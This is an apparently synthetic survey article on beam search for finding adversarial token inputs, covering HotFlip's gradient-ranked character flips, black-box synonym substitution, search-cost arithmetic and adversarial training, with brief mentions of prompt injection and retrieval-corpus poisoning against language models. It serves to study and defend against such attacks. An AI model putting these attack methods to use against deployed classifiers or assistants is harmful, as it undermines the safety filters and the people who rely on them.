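# Beam search for finding adversarial inputs to models that read discrete tokens

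## Adversarial inputs made of tokens, and how beam search looks for them

Beam search is a way of searching a set of possibilities that is too large to examine in full. In each round, it keeps a fixed number of the most promising candidates and builds the next round from them. Since 2017 researchers have used it to find adversarial examples for models that read text. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model's output becomes wrong although the right answer has not changed. For example, if an attacker replaces two words of a favourable film review with synonyms, a human reader still finds it favourable, but a classifier that labelled the original "positive" may label the altered version "negative". The model under attack, here the classifier, is called the victim model. Developers attack their own models to learn how easily they fail, and some add the altered inputs, with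 the correct labels, to the training data.

A model of this kind reads its input as a sequence of tokens, each a symbol from a fixed list. Depending on the model, the tokens are characters, words, pieces of words, or the letters for DNA bases.

### Why tokens are harder to attack than pixels

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004, but the term and the best-known methods come from later work on images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the output of an image classifier by moving the pixel values of a photograph by 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Nobody looking at the picture would notice. To choose the direction of each step they computed the gradient of the model's error J with respect to the input x, that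 is, how fast the error rises as each pixel value rises. The altered image is then

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J),

where ε is the size of the step. One gradient computation settles the direction for every pixel at once.

They explain why this works using a linear model. If the model has weights w, adding a change η to the input shifts the output by w·η. If the input has n values, the weights have an average size of m, and every value moves by ε in the harmful direction, the output shifts by εmn. No value moves by more than ε, but the total shift grows with n, which is large for a photograph because it has many pixels.

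An attacker who works with tokens can't follow the gradient in small steps this way. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but a small step away from the numbers for "good" leads to a point that belongs to no token. The attacker can only replace, insert or delete whole tokens. The gradient describes the slope at the starting point, so it predicts the effect of such jumps only roughly, though the attack HotFlip still uses it as a guide. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (Zhao, Ge and colleagues, 2021) pairs this difficulty with a second one, which is that people notice changes to text, even a change of one character. A token attack therefore can't rely on being invisible, as a pixel attack can, and has to make visible changes that preserve the meaning.

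The search also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has only the model's outputs. Beam search can run on outputs alone if they include probabilities. If the model returns only a label, all the unsuccessful candidates look alike and the search cannot rank them. NIST therefore separates "score-based" black-box attacks from "decision-based" ones, in which the attacker sees only the label. Some authors call an attack "grey-box" if the attacker sees probabilities, but NIST keeps that term for attackers with partial knowledge of the model or its training data.

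### The four parts of an attack

The software library TextAttack, which collects published attacks in one framework, splits every attack into four components. In the case of the film review they look like this:

- The goal states what counts as success. Here it is any label other than the correct one. Other attacks aim at one particular wrong label.
- The permitted edits, which the library calls the transformation, generate altered texts. Here an edit replaces one word with a synonym from a dictionary.
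- The constraints are tests that an altered text must pass, for example that each new word is the same part of speech as the old one, or that the similarity of meaning between old and new text stays above a minimum.
- The search method decides which of the permitted edits to try, and in what combinations.

The scheme has also been used on models other than classifiers. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applies it to language models that review scientific papers, altering a paper to try to raise its rating.

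The search space consists of all altered inputs that the permitted edits can produce and that satisfy every constraint. The search method explores this space but does not change its size. Loosening a constraint can therefore improve an attack's results even if the search itself is no better.

To move about sensibly the search needs a score, a number by which it ranks candidates. For a classifier, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, use

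score(x′) = 1 − F(x′),

where F(x′) is the probability that the victim model gives to the correct label of the original text. The formula takes for granted that this label is still correct for x′. Nothing in the score checks it. If an edit turns a favourable review into a hostile one, the score rises just as it would for a real adversarial example, and only the constraints stand in the way.

Other attacks leave the input as it is and add a trigger, a short token sequence that steers the model's output. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, write this as a minimisation problem: find the trigger t, among all those allowed, with the smallest value of

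Σ L( M(p ⊕ t ⊕ s), y ).

Here M is the model, p and s are the text before and after the trigger, ⊕ joins them, y is the output the attacker wants, and the loss L measures how far the model's output is from y. The sum runs over all the inputs on which the trigger should work. Most attacks of this kind use coordinate search, which improves a fixed-length sequence by repeatedly replacing one token at any position. The loss serves as the score, except that lower values are better.

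### The size of the search space

Take a text of W words, each with T possible substitutes. Every word is then in one of T + 1 states, since it either stays as it is or takes one of its T substitutes. The choices are independent of each other, so the text has (T+1)^W versions. One of these is the original, which leaves

(T+1)^W − 1

altered texts, the figure that Yoo and colleagues give. For a sentence of 20 words with ten substitutes each, this comes to 11^20 − 1, or about 6.7 × 10^20. Call one run of the victim model on one candidate input a query. At a thousand queries a second, trying every version would take some 21 billion years. Allowing the attacker to delete words as well adds one more state per word and makes the space nearly six times larger.

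Limiting the number of edits greatly reduces the number of possible texts. With at most k edits, the attacker chooses j of the W words, for j from 1 to k, and one of T substitutes for each. The number of possible texts is therefore the sum of C(W, j) · T^j, where C(W, j) is the number of ways to pick j words out of W. For the same sentence, a limit of two edits allows 19,200 texts, few enough for an attacker to try them all, while a limit of five allows about 1.6 billion. Exhaustive search is therefore practical for one or two edits in a short text, but soon becomes impractical as the limit rises.

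### The algorithm

Beam search examines a small part of this space. Its one setting is the beam width b, the number of candidates it keeps after each round.

1. Begin with the original text as the only kept candidate.
2. Expand every kept candidate: produce all the texts that differ from it by one further permitted edit, and drop those that fail a constraint.
3. Run the victim model on each of the new texts and compute its score.
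4. If one of them reaches the goal, return it and stop. If there are no new texts, or the limit on edits is used up, stop without a result.
5. Otherwise keep the b texts with the highest scores, discard the rest and go back to step 2.

With b = 1, the procedure keeps only the best candidate, which makes it greedy search. TextAttack's *Search Methods API Reference* describes the library's greedy search as beam search with a width of one. The default width for beam search is eight.

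The cost in the worst case follows from the steps. Round one expands a single text and produces W · T candidates. If each word may change only once, round r expands b texts in which W − r + 1 words are still free, and so produces up to b · (W − r + 1) · T candidates. Over all W rounds this adds up to

T · ( W + b · W(W−1)/2 ).

For the 20-word sentence and a width of eight, the search takes 15,400 queries. If it stops at five edits, it takes 5,800, compared with the 1.6 billion texts that five edits allow. Because of the W² term, a text twice as long takes about four times as many queries. Doubling the width roughly doubles the number of queries.

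Word importance ranking avoids the quadratic growth in queries by fixing the order in which words are attacked before trying any replacement. The attacker masks or deletes each word in turn, notes how far the probability of the correct label falls, and then works down the list from the most important word, keeping the best substitute for each. This takes at most W + W · T queries, or 220 for the same sentence. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) combine ranking with beam search in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. They rank the words first, then run a beam search over the replacements. Each level of the search handles one word, so if it keeps five texts and tries ten replacements in each, it scores 50 texts per level however long the input is.

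When each word may change only once, every candidate in round r of the plain algorithm has exactly r edits. The search therefore checks all its one-edit candidates before any with two edits, so it returns a text with as few edits as any it could have returned. An adversarial text with fewer edits may still exist among the descendants of a discarded candidate.

The other detail concerns step 4, where the published pseudocode of Yoo and colleagues tests only the highest-scoring text for success. This is the text for which the model gives the correct label the lowest probability, so with two labels it must be a success if any text is. With three labels, the test can miss a success. For example, the model might give the correct label 0.40 and the wrong labels 0.35 and 0.25 on the highest-scoring text, and so still classify it correctly. On a lower-scoring text, it might give the correct label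 0.45 and a wrong label 0.50, but the pseudocode would not test that text.

### Where beam search came from

Beam search is older than adversarial examples and comes from speech recognition. In 1971 a group of scientists proposed a five-year programme to build a machine that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a semantic error rate below 10%. A system called Dragon, built at Carnegie Mellon University, searched all possible paths through a network of allowed sentences in parallel, so it found the best path overall. Dragon was accurate for its time but slow.

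Dragon's successor was Harpy, the subject of Bruce Lowerre's doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). Harpy followed only a few of the best paths at once. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Lowerre's supervisor, Reddy, says Harpy pruned everything at each decision point except "a beam of near-miss alternatives around the best path", which limited the exponential growth without backtracking. Unlike Dragon, Harpy was not guaranteed to find the best path. In September 1976 it handled a vocabulary of 1,011 words with 5% errors of meaning, and the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* credits the new search method with meeting the programme's goal.

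Many readers will know beam search from its later use as a decoding method in machine translation and text generation, where it builds an output sentence from a model's predictions. In each round, the decoder adds one token to the end of the unfinished sentences it has kept, and a sentence's score accumulates from the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. An attack instead keeps complete inputs and can edit them at any position. It scores each input using the victim model's output for the whole text, so every edit requires running the model again. Making the same edits in a different order can also produce duplicates, since changing word 3 and then word 7 gives the same text as changing 7 and then 3. A sensible program recognises these duplicates and scores them only once.

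*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes a current form of whole-text editing that starts from a real text and keeps 50 altered versions of it. In each round, the search samples 64 one-token replacements for each version, guided by gradients, and keeps the 50 results with the lowest loss. It then adds 15 more at random so that the beam does not converge too early on near-copies of one text. Other attacks write from left to right, as a decoder does. *ADAPT* (2026) describes one such search that appends tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so a single run of the model both scores a candidate and predicts its next token.

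### An example with three words

A small example shows how a wider beam can help. An attacker may replace three words in a text, each with one substitute, and these edits are labelled A, B and C. The attacker can make at most two edits and succeeds if the score exceeds 0.5, which for a classifier with two labels means that the probability of the correct label has fallen below 0.5. The unaltered text scores 0.10. With a single edit, the text scores 0.30 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.20 for C.

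Greedy search runs all three, keeps A, and tries the two ways of adding to it. AB scores 0.35 and AC scores 0.38. The search has now reached the edit limit and fails after five queries.

With a width of two, the search also keeps B. Expanding A gives AB and AC, and expanding B gives AB again and BC. BC scores 0.60 and succeeds. Since AB needs only one run, the total is six distinct queries.

| Text | Score if the separate effects added up | Actual score | Run by greedy search | Run by width two |
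|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.45 | 0.35 | yes | yes |
| AC | 0.40 | 0.38 | yes | yes |
| BC | 0.35 | 0.60 | no | yes |

The second column adds each edit's own gain to the starting score of 0.10. If gains really added up this way in the model, the best pair would always consist of the two best single edits, so greedy search would find it and a wider beam would only waste computation. A wider beam helps when edits work better together than their separate scores suggest, as B and C do here. This could happen in a review if the classifier relies on "moving" and "superb", and either word is enough for its prediction. Replacing one of them then changes little while the other is still there, but replacing both removes all the evidence.

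The example makes beam search look better than it is, because trying every combination would also have found BC. The formula gives 2^3 − 1 = 7 altered texts, the limit of two edits rules out ABC, and the search with width two ran all of the remaining six. If we add a fourth edit D with a score of 0.15, and CD is the only pair that succeeds, a search of width two keeps A and B, never builds CD, and fails. A search of width three finds it. Zhao and colleagues criticize the plain algorithm for the same reason, that keeping bad candidates early on harms everything that follows. The value of a wide beam depends on how often edits to a real model's input combine as B and C do, and how often they combine as in the additive column, which is an empirical question.

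### Measuring cost and quality

Most work on classifiers measures search effort by the number of queries to the victim model. This count is easy to reproduce, and it is what an attacker pays for when the model sits behind a commercial interface. But it omits the extra computation a gradient needs compared with a forward pass, the computation used by the models that check the constraints, and the difference between querying a large model and a small one. Running time includes all of these but depends on the hardware and on how many candidates it can process in parallel. The candidates within one round of beam search can run in parallel, but the rounds must run in sequence.

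FLOPs, the number of floating-point operations, measure computation independently of the machine. Ben-Tov and Sharif cap each run at 3 × 10^17 FLOPs to compare very different searches fairly. The usual rule of thumb is that a model uses two operations per parameter for each token it reads. A model with eight billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 × 10^12 operations for a 100-token input, so the cap allows about 190,000 queries of that length.

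The main measure of quality is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the search reaches its goal. The number of edits, often given as a percentage of the words, shows how much of the input the search had to change. To check that the meaning is preserved, researchers compare the original and altered texts using a model trained to judge similarity. They commonly measure fluency by perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model. A sharp rise in perplexity suggests awkward or broken wording.

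The measure of meaning is the weakest of these because it comes from another model, which makes its own errors. The beam search of Fazla and colleagues succeeded on every fact-checking text against a version of the language model RoBERTa that had already been trained on adversarial examples. The altered texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when human judges read a sample of altered texts, nearly all from attacks on that model, they found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

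## HotFlip: beam search guided by gradients, 2017–2018

The plain algorithm runs the victim model on every altered text. If the model reads characters, this soon takes a lot of compute, because an attacker can change each letter to any other symbol in the alphabet. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these runs with a white-box attack. It computes the gradient of the model's error for each text in the beam, uses it to estimate how much every possible edit would raise the error, and keeps only the edits with the highest estimates. In one example, a classifier labeled a news item about the hundredth birthday of the township of Soweto "World" with 57% confidence. After one edit changed "mood" to "mooP", it labeled the item "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

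### From a gradient to a ranking of edits

The model receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list of |V| numbers, where |V| is the number of symbols in the alphabet. All the numbers are 0 except for a 1 at the character's position. If the alphabet is k, l, m and n, the letter m is (0, 0, 1, 0). Ebrahimi and colleagues call replacing one character with another a flip. Flipping m to l moves the 1 from the third position to the second, which is the same as adding the vector v = (0, 1, −1, 0).

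Let J(x) be the model's loss on the text x, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The standard first-order estimate of the loss after a change v is

J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x) · v.

Only two entries of v differ from zero, so the product on the right comes down to a difference of two partial derivatives. For a flip from symbol a to symbol b at position i, the estimated gain in loss is

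gain(i, a → b) = ∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a),

where x_i(b) is the entry for b in the vector at position i. Suppose that the text has an m at some position, and that the derivatives there are 0.1 for k, 0.6 for l, −0.2 for m and 0.3 for n. Changing the m to l then promises a gain of 0.8, changing it to n 0.5, and changing it to k 0.3. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass give the derivatives for every symbol at every position, so the attacker can read off the most promising flip in the whole text.

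These derivatives exist even though no text contains half an m and half an l, because the model first multiplies each one-hot vector by a matrix of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent symbols inside the model, and this multiplication also works for fractions. The same estimate can therefore be written as (e_b − e_a) · g, where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two symbols and g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. *CamoDocs* (2026), which describes an attack that plants documents in a collection searched by a language model, still ranks token replacements this way.

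HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of flips. To turn "past" into "pas!t", the attacker flips the fourth character from t to an exclamation mark and the fifth from blank padding to t. Deleting the first letter of "ships" takes five flips, since the remaining letters each move one place to the left and the last place becomes blank. The estimated gain of an edit is the sum of the gains of its flips. An edit near the start of a long word involves many more derivatives than a single flip, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the sum by √(2N), the length of the change vector for N flips. They later found that this correction made little difference.

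For several edits in a row, the search recomputes the gradient after each one. If x₀ is the original text, x₁ the text after edit c₁, and x₂ the text after c₁ and c₂, a path of three edits has the score

score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃,

where each term is the estimated gain of one edit, taken at the text to which it applies. The search ranks its candidates by this score. Because the second term comes from the already altered text, the score can register that an edit has become more valuable since the first one. In the earlier example with three words, the gradient at the original text need not show that B and C work well together, but the gradient at B can.

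If the estimate for c₁ is much too high, the error stays in the path's summed score. By the time the search considers c₃, it has already run the model on x₂, so it could use the true loss there and rank paths by J(x₂) + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃ without extra computation. The two scores gave almost the same success rate in the original experiments. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) report that the true-loss score worked better against translation models, and they adopted it.

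### What the estimate saves

Trying every way of flipping r characters in a text of L characters, with an alphabet of size |V|, would take C(L, r) · |V|^r runs of the model. For 20 flips in 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, this is about 10^64. A beam search of width b that measures the loss of every candidate needs about b · r · L · |V| queries, or 2.8 million for a width of ten. The gradient version needs only about b · r forward passes and as many backward passes, 200 of each. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradient version reduces the total computation about 5,000-fold. The number of passes doesn't depend on the size of the alphabet, which matters more for models that read words, because their vocabularies contain tens of thousands of entries.

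Ebrahimi and colleagues timed the gradient search and the exact search on 100 short texts, which averaged 44 characters and used an alphabet of 80. They gave the gradient search a beam width of ten and the exact search a width of five, because the gradient search examines less in each round. Both searches fooled the classifier on all 100 texts.

| Flips needed | Exact search: share of texts | Exact search: seconds | Gradient search: share of texts | Gradient search: seconds |
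|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 10.3 | 34% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 29% | 70.2 | 29% | 0.93 |
| 3 or more | 12% | 705 | 37% | 2.7 |

Weighted by these shares, the average attack took about 111 seconds with exact losses and 1.3 seconds with gradients. The gradient search needed about one more flip per text, by the count on Ebrahimi, Lowd and colleagues' conference poster for *HotFlip*. The first row shows where the extra flips come from. The exact search tries every possible single flip, so at least 59 of the texts could be broken with one flip. The gradient search found such a flip for only 34 of them, even though it kept the ten flips that looked best.

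### Why the estimate misleads

A first-order estimate leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step, and a flip always covers the full distance from one symbol to another. If the loss between symbols a and b follows the curve 2t − 3t², with t running from 0 at a to 1 at b, the slope at a is 2, so the estimate is that the flip will raise the loss by 2, but it actually lowers the loss by 1. Training also doesn't push the model to behave smoothly between two symbols, because it never includes the points in between.

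In their translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped the character with the highest estimate in every word of a German test set, then compared the estimated rise in loss for each sentence with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the estimates put all the sentences in the right order. For larger vocabularies, the estimate is a poor guide to the single best edit. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, tested it on models that find passages relevant to a search query. The token with the highest estimate was the best replacement 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time, which is far better than chance with some 30,000 tokens to choose from.

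*ADAPT* reports a similar test on the language model Gemma 2 2B, where the aim was to find text that strongly activates a chosen direction inside the model. The sampled replacements that brought an improvement were spread almost evenly across the gradient ranking, but the largest improvements were disproportionately at the top. The gradient estimate is therefore a weak predictor of whether a swap helps at all, but a somewhat better predictor of whether it might help a great deal.

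One remedy is to consider only tokens whose embeddings are close to the current token's, where the estimate is more accurate. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models process abnormally, does this at each step, though it rules out distant tokens that might have worked better. The more common remedy is to use the estimate to pick a shortlist, then run the model on every candidate in it. The usual attack shortlists the 150 best candidates at one random position. Su and colleagues also checked 150 candidates per step, but took the five best at each of 30 positions. Against one retrieval model, this raised by 15 to 17 percentage points the share of queries for which a planted passage reached the top 20 results.

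A model can also be built to have misleading gradients. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier whose gradient points at the first token of the input, whatever the sentence. HotFlip usually wasted its first flip on that token. It changed the original model's prediction with one flip for 31.7% of the sentences, but needed two flips to do so for about the same share on the manipulated model. The manipulated classifier wasn't really harder to fool, since the edits that worked before were still available and a search that measured the true loss could have found them.

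### Results on news articles

The main experiment used AG News, a collection of 120,000 training and 7,600 test articles in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The victim model took characters as input. The attacker could change at most 10% of the characters and no more than one in each word. Every changed word had to be outside the model's vocabulary, so that a typo could not produce a different real word.

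Beam search with a width of ten fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues required the model to give the wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.9. On average, the search changed just over 4% of the characters to reach a confidence of 0.5, and about 5.3% to reach 0.9. About 30% of the adversarial examples had only one or two changes. Greedy search did worse, most clearly when the wrong answer had to have high confidence. Reaching a higher confidence takes more edits, so a bad early choice can do more harm.

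Two controls separate the effect of the gradient from that of the beam. Making the same number of changes at random fooled the model on 2.7% of the articles. A beam search that used random numbers in place of gradients fooled it on 6.2%. Keeping ten candidates therefore helps very little unless the score used to rank them is informative.

The researchers tested whether the altered articles kept their meaning by having crowd workers label 600 articles by topic, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean articles and 85.71% on the altered ones. At least one of three workers gave the right label for about 98% of the articles in both groups, but the share that all three labeled correctly was 8 percentage points lower for the altered articles. This is a lenient test of meaning, because a reader can tell that an article is about sports even when typos obscure some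 of what it says.

### What a wider beam bought

The AG News experiment compares beam widths only in a graph. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) give figures for a classifier that detects abusive comments. They ran HotFlip with widths of one, five and ten, and added HotFlip+, which takes more computation. HotFlip+ uses the gradient only to discard poor flips, then runs the model on the rest and keeps the three texts with the lowest measured toxicity.

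| Search | Flips per text | Flips, without the hardest 15% of texts | Time per attack (width 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1 |
| Width 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| Width 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip+, width 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

Widening the beam from one candidate to five cut the number of flips by two thirds and took hardly any longer, because each flip took more time but the attack needed far fewer of them. Widening it from five to ten doubled the time with almost no further gain. The reduction in flips came from a minority of the texts, as the third column shows. About 15% of the comments mostly repeat the same swear words, and judging from the averages, these took roughly 80 flips at width one and 18 at width five. Width made practically no difference on the other comments. The repetitive comments resemble the earlier review with "moving" and "superb", where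 no single edit removes the evidence.

Exact checking helped on both kinds of text. On the easier comments it saved half a flip, more than any increase in beam width had saved. Inaccurate scores limited the search on these texts. HotFlip+ scored flips more accurately but took nearly three times as long to run as a beam of ten.

Gil and colleagues then removed the search from the attack. They trained a small neural network to imitate the flips that HotFlip+ had found on about 13,800 abusive comments. The network proposed a flip in a single pass and needed no access to the victim model's gradients. It used 5.05 flips per text, about as many as HotFlip with a beam width of five or ten, and was 19 to 39 times faster. The attacker still had to run the search to prepare the training data, but did not have to repeat it for each new text.

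### Words, and models that read pieces of words

HotFlip can flip whole words as easily as characters, but changing a word is much more likely to alter the meaning than a typo is. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the old and new words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and excluded both very common words such as "the" and other forms of the same word. They first retrained the embeddings on film reviews, because standard embeddings put "good" close to "bad". Under these constraints, on a set of sentences from film reviews, the attack produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two flips, or 2% of the sentences the model had classified correctly. For 32 of the 41, at least four of five crowd workers agreed that the sentiment had not changed.

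TextAttack includes a version of this attack with a beam width of ten, a limit of two changed words and a minimum similarity of 0.8. With so few edits, an attacker could try every permitted combination. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not, so it is unclear how many of the failed attacks would have succeeded with a complete search. But the constraints were clearly the main obstacle. When the researchers dropped them and replaced one word per sentence with a string outside the model's vocabulary, the success rate rose to 22.1%.

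Character flips have a different limitation because most current language models read pieces of words. One typo can change how a word splits into pieces, so the flip itself has no gradient. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) returned to measuring the true loss. Its attack, Charmer, first tests which positions in the text matter most, then tries every character at those positions and keeps the best edit. On AG News, it fooled the language model BERT on 98.5% of the articles with an average of 3.7 character edits, in about nine seconds per article. Charmer is a greedy search with an exact score, and its success suggests that a good score can replace a wide beam when the edits are typos.

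### Training on the examples

Ebrahimi and colleagues also used the attack as a defence, training the model on freshly generated adversarial examples alongside the clean data. With a full beam search at the settings of the earlier calculation, each training text would need some 200 forward and backward passes, where ordinary training needs one. The researchers therefore computed the gradient once and applied the flips with the highest estimates all together, changing up to 20% of the characters. This made training four to five times slower than usual. In the translation study, they chose the best edit for each word separately, which avoided sorting all the edits in the text and reduced the slowdown to a factor of three. That is about the minimum for this method, since each text needs one pass to find the flips, one to learn from the clean version and one to learn from the altered version.

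On AG News, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and the error on clean articles from 8.27% to 7.65%. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, only reduced the success rate to 93.59%. Ebrahimi and colleagues say on the poster that the test attack still succeeded so often because it used beam search. The one-shot flips used in training all come from the gradient at the clean text, so the model is never trained on edits that become harmful only after another edit, which are the ones beam search looks for.

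The translation study shows the benefit of using the gradient to choose training examples. The researchers measured translation quality by BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. On French sentences with gradient-chosen typos, an ordinary model scored 5.4, a model trained on random typos of the same kinds scored 13.6, and a model trained on gradient-chosen typos scored 31.9. The last model lost only 0.4 points on clean text. The test attack was also one-shot, so these results don't show how well the model would withstand a beam search.

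### Cheaper search inside training, 2021–2026

Yoo and Qi (2021) say in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that an attack that replaces words can take up to tens of thousands of forward passes to find one example, depending on the search. They used the gradient only to decide which words to attack first, a more limited use than HotFlip's. In an existing black-box attack by word substitution, this cut the time for 1,000 film reviews from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds, and a smaller model for checking similarity of meaning cut it further to 5,988. They generated examples only once per pass through the training data, and for just 20% of it, because they found that more examples were often no better. Training on these examples cut the success rate of the same attack by up to 70% and also lowered that of a related attack not used in training.

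Such protection does not always extend to other kinds of attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that adversarial training against token replacements made a model 3.3 percentage points easier to fool with typos.

Even an efficient search over tokens takes a lot of compute on large language models, so many researchers stopped using it during training. A developer can alter the embeddings directly, so training can use points between tokens, which an attacker limited to text cannot reach. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) introduced this approach, and much later work builds on it. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes how the developer moves the embeddings of a harmful request in small gradient steps towards the point where the model would comply, then trains the model to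 give a safe answer there. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), this method makes models much more robust to attacks on real tokens and uses orders of magnitude less compute. Others perturb the model's intermediate layers instead, according to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026). *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT, a hybrid that adds some token attacks to the continuous ones, takes about as long to run as continuous training alone.

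Researchers disagree about whether continuous attacks can fully replace text attacks in training. The HotFlip poster reported that training on real altered texts protected a classifier better than training on embeddings with added noise. *SecPO* (2026) reports a similar result for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that a language model processes. It tested six versions of continuous training on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each with ten adjustable embeddings and five or ten gradient steps. Ten steps always protected the model better than five, but none of the versions protected it better than training with fixed text attacks. The tests used at most ten steps, so they don't rule out that a longer continuous search would do as well.

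Researchers still follow the 2018 practice of training with an attack that needs little computation and testing with one that needs much more. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained models that rank search results or grade the answers of other models. Their training examples came from a single step of HotFlip-style swaps, typos or inserted sentences. To test against swaps and typos, they ran a beam search with a width of 16, trying 16 variants of each kept text per round for up to 512 rounds, or as many as 131,000 variants per original text. They found that smaller search budgets could make the same models look far more robust than they were.

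## Word substitution with queries alone, 2018–2020

HotFlip needs the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, give the example of Google's Perspective API, which rates how toxic a message is. Anyone could send it a text and get a score, but the model ran on a remote server. Gao and colleagues considered black-box attacks generally more realistic than white-box ones. Over the next two years, several new search methods used only the probabilities that the victim model returns.

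The DeepWordBug attack still relied on typos. A classifier that reads whole words has a fixed dictionary and treats every word outside it as the same "unknown" token. There are about eight billion possible strings of seven letters, while a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 entries, so nearly any random typo turns a word into the "unknown" token.

Typos are also easy to repair. Ren, Deng and colleagues argue in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019) that a spell checker in front of the classifier can remove them. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton built a stronger filter in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), a model trained to recognise misspelled words. A single well-chosen character edit had cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the filter restored it to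 75%. Synonyms pass through both defences because they are spelled correctly, but the attacker needs a source of synonyms and a way to check that the altered text keeps its meaning.

### Where substitutes come from

One source is word vectors, embeddings that a program learns from the contexts in which each word appears. Opposites appear in similar contexts, so they end up close together, as "good" and "bad" did in the HotFlip experiments. In the popular GloVe vectors, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, correct this by moving the vectors so as to minimise the sum of three penalties. If d is one minus the cosine similarity of two vectors, the penalties are

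- max(0, 1 − d) for each known pair of antonyms, which pushes them apart until their vectors are at right angles;
- d for each known pair of synonyms, which pulls them together;
- max(0, d_new − d_old) for each pair of words that were close neighbours at the start, which stops them from drifting apart.

This takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Those of "British" include "London" and "BBC", which are related but not synonyms, so attacks that use these vectors add more filters.

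WordNet, a database of English words, lists synonyms chosen by people, which are more reliable but few. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, found just over three WordNet substitutes per word on average, and none for "pie". They used HowNet instead, which describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. One word may replace another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. This gave 11 to 14 substitutes per word. For a 20-word sentence, going from three substitutes per word to twelve makes the search space about 17 billion times larger. However, the substitutes vary in quality. Those for "pie" include "cake", but also "ham" and "popcorn", which belong to the same category but don't mean the same thing. Such a swap may be harmless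 in a film review, where only the sentiment matters, but it would change a factual statement.

Two attacks from 2020 took their substitutes from BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words. For "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", a synonym list may offer "broke", while BERT uses the rest of the sentence and may offer "terrible". But BERT may also suggest a word that fits the sentence and reverses its meaning, such as "bad" for "good" in "the food was good", an example from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020). *BAE* therefore keeps only suggestions that have the same part of speech as the word they replace and leave the sentence similar enough to the original.

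*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) runs BERT on the text without masking the word to be replaced. Keeping the original word in the input makes BERT's suggestions closer to it in meaning and lets one run of BERT produce candidates for every position. When the victim model classifies sentiment, the attack also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms from the candidates.

### Ranking the words first

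DeepWordBug ranks the words by replacing each in turn with the "unknown" token. Gao and colleagues also tried scores designed for models that read from left to right, such as the change in the model's output when a word is added to the words before it, or to the words after it. The attack then puts typos into the highest-ranked words until it reaches a limit on character edits. It doesn't compare different typos for the same word, so it needs only about one query per word.

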